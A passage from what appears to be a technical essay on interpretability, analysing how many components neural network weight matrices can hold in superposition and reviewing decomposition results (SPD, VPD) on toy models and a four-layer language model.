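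The researchers think the calculations could stay accurate for many more layers if some layers only cleaned up errors, but fitting in many more circuits seems very difficult to them. The clean-up would need extra layers, and it works only for values from a fixed set, such as an indicator that must be 0 or 1. A rotated vector can have any angle, so there is nothing to round it to. The researchers could also have stored the indicators once and copied them through the network, since the same circuits stay active throughout. They didn't, because they expect that in a real network, earlier computations determine which circuits later layers use.

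The results left the researchers wondering how language models memorise so much, and they offer two speculative explanations. Circuits for memorised facts may be shallow, so errors have fewer layers in which to build up. The facts may also not be independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, and one circuit could serve both. If so, a model could have far fewer separate components in its weights than facts it knows.

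### One active circuit and no noise

The rotation network's problems began when inactive circuits became active. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction that forces inactive circuits to stay off, but allows only one active circuit. The construction divides each layer into blocks of neurons, each as wide as one small circuit. The input consists of a vector and two codes, which specify the block where the vector starts and the block where it goes next.

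The second code puts a very large negative bias on every block in the next layer except the one it specifies, so only that block can be active. The weights between the two blocks carry out one layer of the circuit. In the following layer, the codes swap roles and the vector returns to its first block. It alternates between the two blocks until the calculation is done. Each ordered pair of blocks has its own part of the weight matrix, so circuits can share neurons without sharing the weights between blocks, and the error is exactly zero.

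The author prefers such solutions because neural networks can greatly amplify small changes in their inputs, which makes it hard to get concrete numbers from a formula with noisy intermediate layers. But the construction relies on its input to specify which circuit to run. The author later suggested in a comment that the input could also encode the circuit's weights. The large network would then need only a general-purpose emulator, and the number of circuits it could run would no longer depend on its size. Any claim about how many circuits fit into a network must therefore limit what the inputs may contain.

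The smallest case is the 64-circuit example that Bushnaq and colleagues used to show why rank alone does not measure simplicity. Its eight starting blocks and eight destinations give 64 pairs. When each block is one neuron wide, each circuit's part of the matrix is a single number. The layers are 21 neurons wide, so the matrix holds about three times as many circuits as it has rows or columns.

Yet eight rank-one matrices can replace all 64 circuits, because circuits that end at the same neuron share a write vector and can merge. Counting rank-one terms can therefore undercount circuits, even when interference is zero and every circuit works perfectly. It can also overcount wider circuits, since each may need several rank-one terms.

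### Boolean circuits

If every value is either 0 or 1, the network can round errors away, so depth is no longer an obstacle. Hänni and colleagues proved that networks of width d with layers for error correction can imitate sparse logical circuits whose width is about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, and whose depth is any polynomial in d. For d = 10,000, that width is about a million values per layer.

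Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout of each feature to stay within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every input. This is stricter than requiring that some threshold separate the inputs on which the feature is present from those on which it is absent. Under that weaker condition, the gap between the readout's values on the two sets of inputs may be tiny, and they show that it can then be impossible to read the AND of two such features even after another layer. How much interference is tolerable therefore depends on the next computation, which may need a larger gap than a yes-or-no decision would.

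The exponent of 1.5 is lower than the exponent of 2 in the corrected construction, partly because Hänni and colleagues build on a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. Each pair must therefore share at least one neuron. If each feature connects to S of d neurons at random, two features share about S²/d neurons, so S must be at least about √d. Substituting S = √d into the single-layer limit of d²/(zS) gives d^1.5/z. When each component needs only a few neurons, the limit stays close to d².

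Tolerable interference also depends on how the network reads its features. Borobia and colleagues show that with many more features than dimensions, the largest error of any linear readout is at least about 1/√d, however the features are arranged. A threshold can still recover exact zeros and ones from the same activations. In 10,000 dimensions, each linear readout has a typical error of about 0.01. With a million features and S = 100, each neuron reads about 10,000 features, so the combined error is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, as large as the signal. Adler and Shavit threshold after every stage to stop these errors from being passed on, and achieve nearly quadratic capacity.

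All of these networks are hand-built or exist only in proofs. In their survey, Shi and colleagues found no result guaranteeing that gradient training reaches such constructions. These constructions show how much interference a network could be designed to tolerate, and a trained network may tolerate less.

### Removing components on purpose

So far, interference has been small because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. Ablation can undo this cancellation. In the earlier example with N = d = 1,000, S = 5, C = 5,000 and one active feature, removing the idle components that lower a neuron's input raised that neuron's noise from 0.16 to about 0.32.

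About half of a neuron's 25 components remain after such a removal, and each raises the neuron's input by 0.025 on average. Each component in this example writes to all its neurons with the same sign, so a single choice of removals raises the inputs of all 1,000 neurons at once. The typical neuron's input stays below the threshold of 0.5, but a few per cent of the neurons now fire by mistake, up from about one in a thousand.

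The damage from a chosen removal grows with the number of components that share a neuron. With n components, random noise grows as √n, but the noise after a chosen removal grows as n. The second is about 0.4√n times the first, which is 2 times for 25 components and 4 times for 100. In the associative memory, where 10,000 terms contributed to each score, a chosen removal raised the noise about thirtyfold.

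In the example, the matrix can hold about 8,000 components before a chosen removal pushes the typical neuron over its threshold. When N and d grow together, this capacity grows as d^1.5, while the capacity under random removals, whose noise cancels, grows as d². A matrix can therefore hold more components than dimensions even under the harshest form of ablation, but considerably fewer than under random removals.

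When Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD, they had to decide how strictly to test a decomposition by removing components. Removing them at random had proved too lenient, because an optimiser could find particular removals that did far more damage. An unrestricted optimiser would make the test too strict, because it could keep only the idle components whose noise had one sign, and the test would then reject decompositions that the researchers would consider valid. They therefore made the optimiser use the same removals for every sequence in a batch.

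The restriction works because a component that lowers a neuron's input on one text may raise it on another. In our example, removals tuned to one input would reduce the noise on an unrelated input from 0.16 to 0.11, because half the components are gone. If the adversary had to use one set of removals for 100 unrelated inputs, it could raise the noise by at most about 0.03 on each. It could still easily exploit a real flaw in the decomposition, such as two large terms that cancel on many inputs.

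Bushnaq and colleagues justify the restriction by pointing to how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the components that matter for biology. The model should then behave as before on other subjects. This set of removals is very unlikely to match the random interference on an unrelated input, and if it did, the model would do worse only on that input.

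The evaluation used this shared-removal test. Training used a scheme that needed less compute, in which each position in a batch had its own removals, carried over to new text in the next batch, with three optimisation steps per batch. In principle, the decomposition could learn to keep such an optimiser stuck among harmless removals, so the evaluation restarted the optimisation for each batch and ran more steps.

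In the finished decomposition, partly removing unneeded components at random raised the prediction loss modestly, from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84. The change is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27 per cent of its training.

Removals chosen by optimisation did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities for the next token. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, when the model's text was still not complete nonsense, and rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most about 10.8, so by the end the model was confidently wrong.

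Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded components therefore wrecks the model. This could be because the decomposition wrongly marks some components as unneeded, or because the optimiser is exploiting harmless interference despite the restriction. The single-layer estimate favours the first explanation, because removals shared across 128 sequences should gain little from random noise. But the estimate assumes unrelated inputs and ignores depth, and in the rotation network a small disturbance grew quickly once it started to switch on idle neurons.

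The test may also be too strict because VPD tests rank-one terms separately, even if several of them always work together as one mechanism. When two terms cancel on some input, both count as needed because the adversary can remove just one. If they were a single part of rank two, the adversary could only remove them together, which would be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

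They suspect that much greater robustness is achievable, but have no fully satisfying answer to how much is necessary. They suggest testing the removals that people would realistically make, on the inputs they care about. That is sensible for editing a model, but it makes the number of components depend partly on the intended use. A more direct check would be to apply the removals found on one batch to fresh text. If the damage persisted, the decomposition would be at fault, but if it mostly disappeared, the optimiser would have been fitting the noise. The published divergences can't distinguish the two, because each measures the damage on the same batch for which the optimiser chose the removals.

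## Whether components can outnumber parameters

So far, the number of components has stayed well below the number of parameters. In the associative memory with 10,000 pairs, there were 1 per cent as many components as parameters. A much stronger claim is that C can exceed P = Nd. For the matrix that feeds the neurons in the four-layer language model, that would mean more than 2,359,296 components.

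Bushnaq and Jake Mendel rejected this claim in *Circuits in Superposition*, writing that "there is no superposition in parameter space". They argued that a network can have more features than its activation spaces have dimensions, but can't implement more distinct operations than its parameter space has dimensions. This is right for components that we can remove one at a time, but not for some looser kinds of operation. Also, one of their two arguments limits the number of bits, not the number of parameters.

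### The case against

One argument comes from interference in a construction for packing small networks into a large one, where the noise becomes as large as the signal when the number of components, C, reaches the number of parameters, P. The single-layer formula gives the same result. It puts the noise on a neuron at about √(zCS/(Nd)), which is √(C/P) in the most favourable case, where one component is active and writes to one neuron.

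This is evidence about one way of arranging components. Bushnaq and Mendel expect all constructions to reach roughly the same limit in very wide networks, but they don't prove it. For random associative memories, Barnfield and colleagues proved that no matrix can recall every pair once 2C ln C exceeds d². In that task the matrix must match each key to one of C answers, so the proof doesn't cover simpler tasks.

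The other argument is that every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and the parameters have to contain those bits. Bushnaq and Mendel write, "We can't specify more operations than we have bits to specify them in." But a parameter usually holds more than one bit, so this limit alone doesn't rule out having more operations than parameters.

The similar phrase "weight superposition" can cause confusion here. Olah and colleagues use it in their note on the Transformer Circuits Thread to describe the weights between pairs of features, and they say it is unavoidable when two layers both hold features in superposition. If a 768×768 matrix connects 24,576 features to another 24,576, there are about 604 million such weights and only 589,824 parameters. Each weight is g·Wf for a feature f in one layer and a feature g in the next, so W determines all of them and they can't vary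 independently. These weights outnumber the parameters about a thousandfold, but they are not parts of the matrix.

### More terms than parameter space has dimensions

Because parameter space has only Nd dimensions, more than Nd components are always linearly dependent, which means that some numbers a_c, not all zero, satisfy

Σ a_c u_c v_cᵀ = 0.

Multiplying each component by 1 + t·a_c, for any number t, then leaves W exactly as it was.

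The five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart make this concrete. Give each vector f the term 0.4·f fᵀ. The five terms add up to the 2×2 identity matrix, which has four parameters. Now go round the circle and multiply the terms by 2, 1.31, 0.19, 0.19 and 1.31. One term has doubled and two have nearly vanished, but the sum is still the identity. (Four of these terms would already be dependent, because a term that reads and writes along the same direction is a symmetric matrix, and symmetric 2×2 matrices have only three free entries. With separate read and write vectors, four terms can be independent, but five can't.)

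If components outnumber parameters, they are no longer linearly independent. This would undermine one use that Bushnaq and colleagues propose for a decomposition, describing each training step as strengthening some components and weakening others. With dependent components, infinitely many such descriptions fit the same step, and even a step that changed nothing could be described as a large rearrangement. Their own decomposition allows 38,912 terms for about 28 million parameters, far below the number at which this problem becomes unavoidable.

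Dependence matters partly because, in neurons with a threshold, it prevents the components from having separate functions under the strict form of ablation. A short proof shows this. Suppose that for each component there is an input on which it alone determines some neuron's state. On that input, the neuron's weighted sum is above the threshold whenever the component is present and below it whenever the component is absent, whichever other components we remove.

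Suppose the component contributes g to the sum, the other components that raise the sum contribute p in total, and the rest lower it by n in total. If we keep the component and remove the others that raise the sum, we get g − n, which must be above the threshold. If we remove the component and everything that lowers the sum, we get p, which must be below the threshold. Therefore g is greater than p + n.

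If the components were linearly dependent, we could take the one whose coefficient a_c is largest in absolute value and write it as a sum of the others, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Its contribution to its own neuron would then be at most p + n. But we have just seen that g is larger than that, so the components are linearly independent, and there can be at most P of them.

The proof covers a single matrix with fixed inputs. It doesn't assume that the components are random or rarely active, but it does depend on the strict test. Under random removals, the contributions p and n largely cancel, so g no longer has to exceed their sum, and the limit depends on the noise estimate instead.

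### How many bits a parameter holds

The information argument also gives a definite number. Suppose each component is an independent choice among k options, and each parameter carries b usable bits. There are k^C combinations of choices but at most 2^(bP) distinguishable settings of the matrix. Each combination needs its own setting, so

C ≤ bP / log₂ k.

Each parameter holds far fewer usable bits than the 16 or 32 a computer uses to store it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to generalise from. They measured how much a trained model shortened the description of its training data. As the datasets grew, this reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers,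 so doubling the storage added only 9 per cent.

If the same average holds for the neuron-feeding matrix, that matrix stores about 8.5 million bits. This is an extrapolation, since the average comes from whole models. The table shows the resulting limits.

| Options per component | Bits per component | Most components | Components per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.5 million | 3.6 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 2.4 million | 1.0 |
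| 1,000 | 10 | 850,000 | 0.36 |
| 50,277 (the model's vocabulary) | 15.6 | 540,000 | 0.23 |

Based on information capacity alone, then, mechanisms that each encode one yes-or-no choice could outnumber the parameters by more than three to one, but mechanisms that each encode a choice among more than about a dozen options couldn't outnumber them at all.

The break-even point depends on b, and measurements of b vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter for models trained on each fact 1,000 times, and 0.7 bits after rounding the weights to 4-bit integers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range in the literature as 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random labels. At that rate the matrix could hold at most 1.85 million one-bit mechanisms,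 fewer than it has parameters.

All these figures describe what training achieved, and weights set by hand can hold more. Adler and Shavit cite a result that, under some assumptions, a network can memorise Q arbitrary input-output pairs with about √Q parameters, although the parameters still need about Q bits in total. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a thousand parameters could store a million pairs if each parameter held a thousand bits. Similarly, Shi and colleagues point out that the finite width of the activations limits the number of distinguishable messages only if their precision is also specified.

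For larger circuits, the limit on their number doesn't depend on the precision of the weights. A circuit w neurons wide has w² weights per layer. If these have the same b-bit precision as the large network's weights, and every setting of them makes the circuit behave differently, the circuit needs bw² bits per layer. A network of width D has bD² bits per layer, so it can hold at most D²/w² such circuits. Together, the circuits have no more parameters than the network, as *Circuits in Superposition 2* also concludes.

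*Ping pong computation in superposition* uses the same count but calls it naive, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so a circuit can need fewer bits than its weights could carry. The bits can also arrive with the input, as in the emulator scheme, which the paper calls "obviously pretty silly" because a real network would have to store those bits somewhere.

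A rank-one matrix of this shape has 3,839 free numbers. If every component needed all of its own numbers at full precision, the matrix could hold only 2,359,296/3,839, or about 614 components, fewer than its rank of 768. A matrix with more components than dimensions must therefore get most of the information in its read and write vectors from elsewhere, such as the directions along which other layers already store features. In the associative memory, the keys and answers are given, and each component records only which answer goes with which key. At the limit that Barnfield and colleagues proved, these pairings amount to about 0.72 bits per parameter.

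### Two patterns per weight

The perceptron is the strongest counterexample to the idea that parameters limit everything, and one of the oldest. It is a single neuron that outputs only whether its weighted sum is above or below a threshold. Its weight matrix has one row, so P = d. To test it, we assign a random yes or no to each of a set of random patterns and find how many it can classify correctly at once.

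*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines a perceptron's capacity as the largest number of patterns for which it can learn at least half of all possible labellings. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem puts this at 2d. We can check this by hand for two weights and a threshold of zero. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, the perceptron's answer to each pattern flips twice, when the vector is at right angles to the pattern. Four patterns in different directions give eight flips and therefore eight labellings, half of the 16 possible.

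When the number of weights, d, is large, a perceptron can learn almost any labelling of fewer than 2d patterns but almost no labelling of more than 2d. A neuron with 1,000 weights can therefore store nearly 2,000 random associations. This doesn't violate the information limit, because each association contains one bit, so each weight only has to store about two bits.

But the associations are not separate parts of the weights. Adding up all the patterns, with a plus sign for yes and a minus sign for no, gives each association its own term but produces many errors. If the patterns have length 1, each pattern's own term contributes 1 to its score in the right direction. At 2d patterns, the other terms add noise of about √2, so roughly 24 per cent of the answers come out wrong. Weights that get every answer right have to balance the patterns against one another. The independence proof also rules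 out any other way of dividing the weights. With 1,000 weights, at most 1,000 associations can each have a part that alone decides the answer.

The patterns also don't depend on particular weights. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) considers perceptrons that can leave some of their inputs unused. By its formula, a perceptron with 1,000 inputs can typically learn 400 patterns from any 250 of those inputs.

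Counting associations may reveal little about the weights, as correlated patterns show. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* examines patterns that come in pairs. If the two patterns in each pair are identical and need the same answer, storing one automatically stores the other, so the capacity doubles to four patterns per weight even though the neuron does nothing more than before.

The capacity of two per weight also assumes that the right answer may win by the slightest margin. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) gives Elizabeth Gardner's formula for the case where every weighted sum must clear the threshold by a margin κ, measured in units of the sum's typical size:

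capacity per weight = 1 / ∫ (z + κ)² φ(z) dz, with z running from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. When κ is zero, the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2. A margin of 0.5 lowers the capacity to 0.96, and a margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52. Since later layers add noise of their own, a neuron in a deep network needs some margin, and a moderate one is enough to bring the associations back below the number of weights.

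### Adler and Shavit's lower bound

Adler and Shavit proved a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs to compute a given number of features. They consider a fixed architecture whose parameters alone determine which of many tasks it performs. Different tasks need different parameters, so almost every task in a class of M tasks needs at least log₂ M bits of parameters.

They apply this to two kinds of task. In one, which they call Neural Permutation, the network receives a list of on-or-off features and must output them in a prescribed order. In the other, it must compute the logical AND of m′ chosen pairs of inputs, also in a prescribed order. There are m′! possible orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′·log m′. For 1,000 features this is about 8,530 bits.

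The proof needs no assumption about activation functions or connections, and it holds whether or not the features are in superposition. Assuming that each parameter carries a constant number of bits, the number of parameters, like the number of bits, must grow at least as fast as m′·log m′. If the parameters form square matrices, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′·log m′).

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a single 1,000×1,000 matrix could store an arbitrary ordering of at most about 220,000 features, roughly a fifth of its one million parameters. If all 16 bits of each parameter were usable, the limit would be about 870,000 features, still fewer than the number of parameters.

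Allowing a network to make some mistakes doesn't greatly reduce the number of bits it needs. As in an error-correcting code, Adler and Shavit select tasks that differ on so many inputs that no single network can stay within the error limit on two of them. A network that reorders 1,000 features and may be wrong on 10 per cent of the inputs still needs about 6,570 bits. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound, with about √m′·log m′ neurons, although the size of these networks grows exponentially with the number of active features.

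The bound applies to almost every task in a class, but some tasks can be much easier to specify. The function that a trained language model computes may be one of them. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the result by training the same architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text. If every shuffle produced a clearly different model, the parameters would need on the order of r·log r bits for a text of r words, but Adler and Shavit don't prove that the models would differ in this way.

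Much of the information that the parameters must hold specifies the order of the outputs. Adler and Shavit also consider networks that may output their ANDs in any order, so that the parameters only have to specify which pairs to use. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs. Choosing half of these takes about two bits per AND, which at 3.6 bits per parameter would allow about 1.8 ANDs per parameter. If the network has to compute the AND of every pair, there is nothing to choose, and the lower bound on the number of parameters falls to zero.

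### Functions and removable parts

The network of Hänni and colleagues does compute every pair. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the million features that it can handle at a width of 10,000 form 500 billion ANDs, while each weight matrix has only 100 million parameters. The ANDs follow a single rule, so the weights don't have to specify them one by one. (Something outside the layer still has to know which neurons to average to read a particular AND.)

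Whether C can exceed P therefore depends on what counts as a component. Components can outnumber parameters if we count everything the weights compute correctly, such as a stored association or a logical function of the input, as they do in the perceptron and in this network. The claim that C can exceed P fails if we count only terms of the sum that we can remove without disturbing the others. The independence proof rules it out for threshold neurons under the strict test, and under random removals interference overwhelms the signal by the time C reaches P. In the network that computes the AND of every pair of features, no term belongs to a single AND, and removing the term for one feature would disable about a million ANDs.

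## Component counts in toy models and a language model

Decompositions of trained networks have so far found far fewer components than the theory allows. In toy models, decomposition finds more components than a matrix's rank, but never more than its larger dimension. In the four-layer language model, the total number of components across all the decomposed matrices is about half the matrices' combined rank. Some single matrices in that model may still have more components than their rank, but the published totals aren't enough to tell.

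### Five features in two dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested SPD on the toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions. They gave SPD 20 rank-one terms to describe the model's weight matrix, which has two rows and five columns. Five of the terms each matched one column of the matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

We know in advance that each column should be a component here, because when only the third feature is present, the output depends on the third column and deleting the other four hardly changes it. SPD's terms matched the columns' directions to three decimal places and their lengths to within 1 per cent. In a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, SPD recovered all 40 columns about as precisely. APD's parts for the same two models were about 10 per cent too short.

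The rank-two matrix has five components, and the rank-ten matrix has 40. Each count equals the matrix's larger dimension, which is half the number of parameters in the first matrix and a tenth in the second. Both counts exceed the rank, but this is easy to achieve because each weight belongs to exactly one component. Splitting a matrix into whole columns can never give more components than columns, so we can't use this model to find out whether a trained matrix ever has more components than its larger dimension.

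### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The network that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons looked like a harder test, because its components have to share neurons. Each of its 100 input features has a fixed random vector in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. For a feature with strength x between −1 and 1, the network should output x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already carries x, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(x).

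The input matrix has 50 rows and 1,000 columns, and SPD split it into 100 components, one for each feature. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on a single feature at strength 0.75, only that feature's component was causally important. They also measured how much each neuron contributes to each feature's function by multiplying the strengths of the neuron's connections from the feature and to the output. The components closely reproduced the resulting 5,000 values.

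The count of 100 depends on a suitable penalty on causal importance. When the penalty was too weak, several components were active for the same feature. When it was too strong, the importances fell well below one and the decomposition reproduced the network's output poorly.

Bushnaq and colleagues then spread the neurons over more layers. With two layers of 25 neurons, SPD again found 100 components, each using neurons in both layers. With three layers of 17 neurons and 102 features, it found 102. A component that spans several layers needs a rank-one term in each input matrix, so a matrix with 17 rows can have about 102 terms, six times its rank. These results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the components' contributions were also slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand why.

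| Matrix | Components found | Rank at most | Larger dimension | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features (2 × 5) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Forty features (10 × 40) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Input matrix, one layer (50 × 1,000) | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Each input matrix, two layers (25 × 1,000) | about 100 | 25 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Each input matrix, three layers (17 × 1,000) | about 102 | 17 | 1,000 | 17,000 |

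The output matrices are missing from the table because SPD treated them as a single block, which in the one-layer network has rank 50.

### Does the network compute a hundred functions?

The random feature vectors have the unintended effect of making the task easier. They overlap by about 0.03, so when one feature is active at strength a, the network's readout has a small error in each of the other 99 outputs. The squares of these errors add up to about 0.1a².

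A simple solution gives each neuron one function and ignores the other 50. Half the features then have no neuron, and a feature's ReLU is zero half the time, so the missing functions contribute an average error of about 0.25a². The leak is large enough to matter compared with this error. Training can reduce the total error considerably by cancelling some of the leak, a linear correction that doesn't require computing any more functions.

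In the post *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argued that this is what happens. They traced the network's advantage over the simple solution to the leak. When they removed the leak and kept the features sparse, the trained network no longer beat the simple solution.

SPD's count can still be right, but it means less than it seemed to, because the same count would be valid even if the neurons computed only 50 functions well. The 100 feature vectors are linearly independent, so we can describe everything the input matrix does to them with a table of 50 rows and 100 columns, one column for each feature. SPD's components correspond to these columns, which is the same kind of split as in the five-feature model.

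An experiment from July 2025 suggests that training may not favour the sparse arrangements the theory relies on. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs with a limited number of neurons. It learned a dense solution in which every neuron contributed to every output. In the single-layer estimate, C must stay well below Nd/(zS), where S is the number of neurons each component writes to. If S equals N, the limit falls to d/z, which is at most the number of input dimensions. Dense solutions can work well, but the estimate gives no reason to expect them to contain many separate components.

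The loss function seems to matter. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim penalised the fourth power of the error, the layer did appear to compute all 100 functions. That result makes the toy task an example of computation in superposition again, but it doesn't change the comparison with the matrix's dimensions.

### Live terms in the language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of their four-layer language model, six in each layer. Two of the six carry information into and out of the MLP neurons, and the other four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in a text. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

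Bushnaq and colleagues counted 9,972 of VPD's 38,912 available terms as live, meaning that each term's causal importance, averaged over the data, was more than one millionth. On average, the model needed 205 of these live terms, or about 2 per cent, at each position in a text.

| Layer | Live terms | Share of combined rank limit | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
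| 1 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so the combined limit for all 24 is 18,432. The number of live terms is just over half of that limit and about 27 per cent of the matrices' combined larger dimensions, which total 36,864. There is about one live term for every 2,800 parameters. These three measures show no sign that the model as a whole has more components than dimensions.

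The number of terms in each matrix also limited how many components VPD could find. The matrix that feeds the neurons had 3,072 terms, equal to its larger dimension, so its live terms couldn't have outnumbered that dimension. The query and key matrices had 512 terms each, fewer than their rank limit. Only the attention value and output matrices (1,024 terms each) and the matrix that carries the neurons' results back (3,584 terms) had more terms than their larger dimension.

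In layer 1, some matrices had far fewer components than their maximum possible rank of 768. The query matrix had 15 live terms, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. Rank is not a lower limit on the number of components either, because live terms only have to account for what the model uses. A matrix of rank 768 still takes at least 768 rank-one terms to write exactly, but the remaining terms, and the extra term that makes the sum exact, can hold weights that make no difference on the data.

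### Whether a single matrix exceeds its rank

A low total can hide a high count in one matrix. The two MLP matrices are the most likely places to look, because their larger dimension is four times their rank limit and VPD gave them the most terms. Bushnaq and colleagues' table of live terms gives totals for whole layers, with no separate counts for the MLP matrices. (Their interactive browser sorts the terms by matrix, so the underlying data should be able to answer the question.)

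For layer 1, the totals are enough to show that neither MLP matrix has more than 768 live terms. The attention matrices account for 386 of the layer's 848 live terms, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together.

Layer 0 has 3,709 live terms, which would have to be distributed unusually for every matrix to stay within its rank. The query and key matrices can have at most 512 live terms each, because VPD gave them only that many. If the other four matrices stay within their rank limit of 768, the layer can have at most 4,096 live terms. The six matrices would therefore have to hold about 91 per cent of their combined maximum. In layer 3, the figure is 85 per cent.

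At least one of layer 0's two MLP matrices must have more live terms than its rank of 768 unless the four attention matrices together have at least 2,173 of the layer's 3,709 live terms. Layer 1's attention matrices have 386 in total. If layer 0's attention matrices had the same share of their layer's live terms as layer 1's, about 46 per cent, the two MLP matrices would average about 1,000 live terms each.

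This makes an excess over rank quite likely in layers 0 and 3, but layer 1 is a poor guide to the others. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological", partly because the terms that feed its neurons have particularly many strong interactions. Their measure of interference between two terms combines how strongly the terms connect to the same neurons with how often the model needs both at once. In layer 0, most pairs interact far less than a term interacts with itself, and many of the exceptions involve related terms or a few terms that interact with almost every other term.

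The single-layer estimate also predicts a modest excess over rank for a model of this size. The model needs about 8.5 terms per matrix at each position. Suppose that each component of the matrix that feeds the neurons writes to five of them, and that the tolerable noise is 0.16, as in the earlier example with one active component. The estimate then allows about 1,400 components, which is more than the rank limit of 768 but less than half of the larger dimension. Five is only an assumption, and the residual stream also carries features that this matrix does not use, which would add noise and lower the estimate. Still, a network this small could be using computation in superposition even if none of its matrices has more components than its larger dimension.

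### Do the live terms have separate jobs?

A live term counts as a component only if it has its own function, as many of the terms in layer 1 seem to. For example, one term in the key matrix responds to the word "it", one in the value matrix responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one in the output matrix is active in the titles and introductions of texts, especially scientific papers.

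Bushnaq and colleagues tested this more systematically by giving a language model several texts in which a term was active and one in which it wasn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Once they ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD's terms scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way. The result shows that the inputs on which a term is active have something in common, but the test doesn't measure what the term does to the output.

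An editing experiment gives more direct evidence for one term, which responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues edited the term's write vector by adding a vector that makes "o" a more likely next token, and the model began to complete emoticons with surprised faces. According to Goodfire's summary, the side effects were about as small as those of ordinary fine-tuning, although fine-tuning still performed better overall. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this example because only a few terms seemed to be specific to the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how many other terms can be edited as cleanly.

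Other terms have very general functions. In layer 1, the model needs one query term on 97 per cent of tokens and one key term on nearly all of them, and together they direct attention to the most recent tokens. Terms like these could combine several mechanisms. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing VPD pointed out that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. The number of live terms would then understate the number of mechanisms.

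The count could also be too high, because several terms may always work together as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group terms that aims for the shortest description of which parts the model uses. Merging two terms shortens the description when the model needs both, because one name covers them, but lengthens it when the model needs only one, because the description then includes an unnecessary term. A constant, α, sets the relative weight of these two effects.

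Bushnaq and colleagues' rule favours merging two equally common terms among k groups if α is less than (q/(1 − q))·(log₂ k)/2, where q is the probability that the model needs one term given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups, the rule would merge terms with a q of only 14 per cent if α = 1, but q would have to exceed 60 per cent if α = 10. The number of groups therefore depends heavily on α, which they did not tune carefully. They found most terms interpretable without grouping and rarely used it.

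### Giving VPD more terms

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many terms to check whether the number of live terms reflected the network or just the number of terms they supplied. The number supplied ranged from about 19,500 to 156,000, but the number of live terms stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

This experiment used a different definition, counting a term as live if it is active at least once in a million tokens. That is why the main decomposition has 9,972 live terms by the first definition but no more than about 7,000 by this one. Both definitions need a cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues say that averages of causal importance usually fall into two clearly separated groups, whereas counts of the inputs on which a term is active are harder to interpret because they include many tiny, meaningless activations.

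Transcoders, by contrast, are prone to feature splitting, and nearly all of their latents were live whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. The sparsity and accuracy of the VPD runs also stayed roughly constant, so VPD doesn't seem to have kept its count down by sacrificing either.

The total number of live terms in the model hardly changed when four times as many terms were available, which is good evidence that a lack of available terms isn't why so few are live. If the increase was the same for every matrix, the matrix that feeds the neurons would have about 12,300 terms available, well above its larger dimension.

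Other settings might still change the count. Bushnaq and colleagues note in their training advice that too small a penalty on frequently used terms tends to produce fewer terms, each with several unrelated functions. This experiment varied the number of available terms and not the penalty, so the flat count shows that the result didn't depend on how many terms were available over the range tested, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the penalty.

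### Different runs find different terms

A stable count doesn't guarantee that VPD finds the same components each time. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds, matched each vector with the most similar one from another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. An average of 1 would mean perfect agreement between runs.

| Vectors or matrices compared | Average best similarity | Before training |
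|---|---|---|
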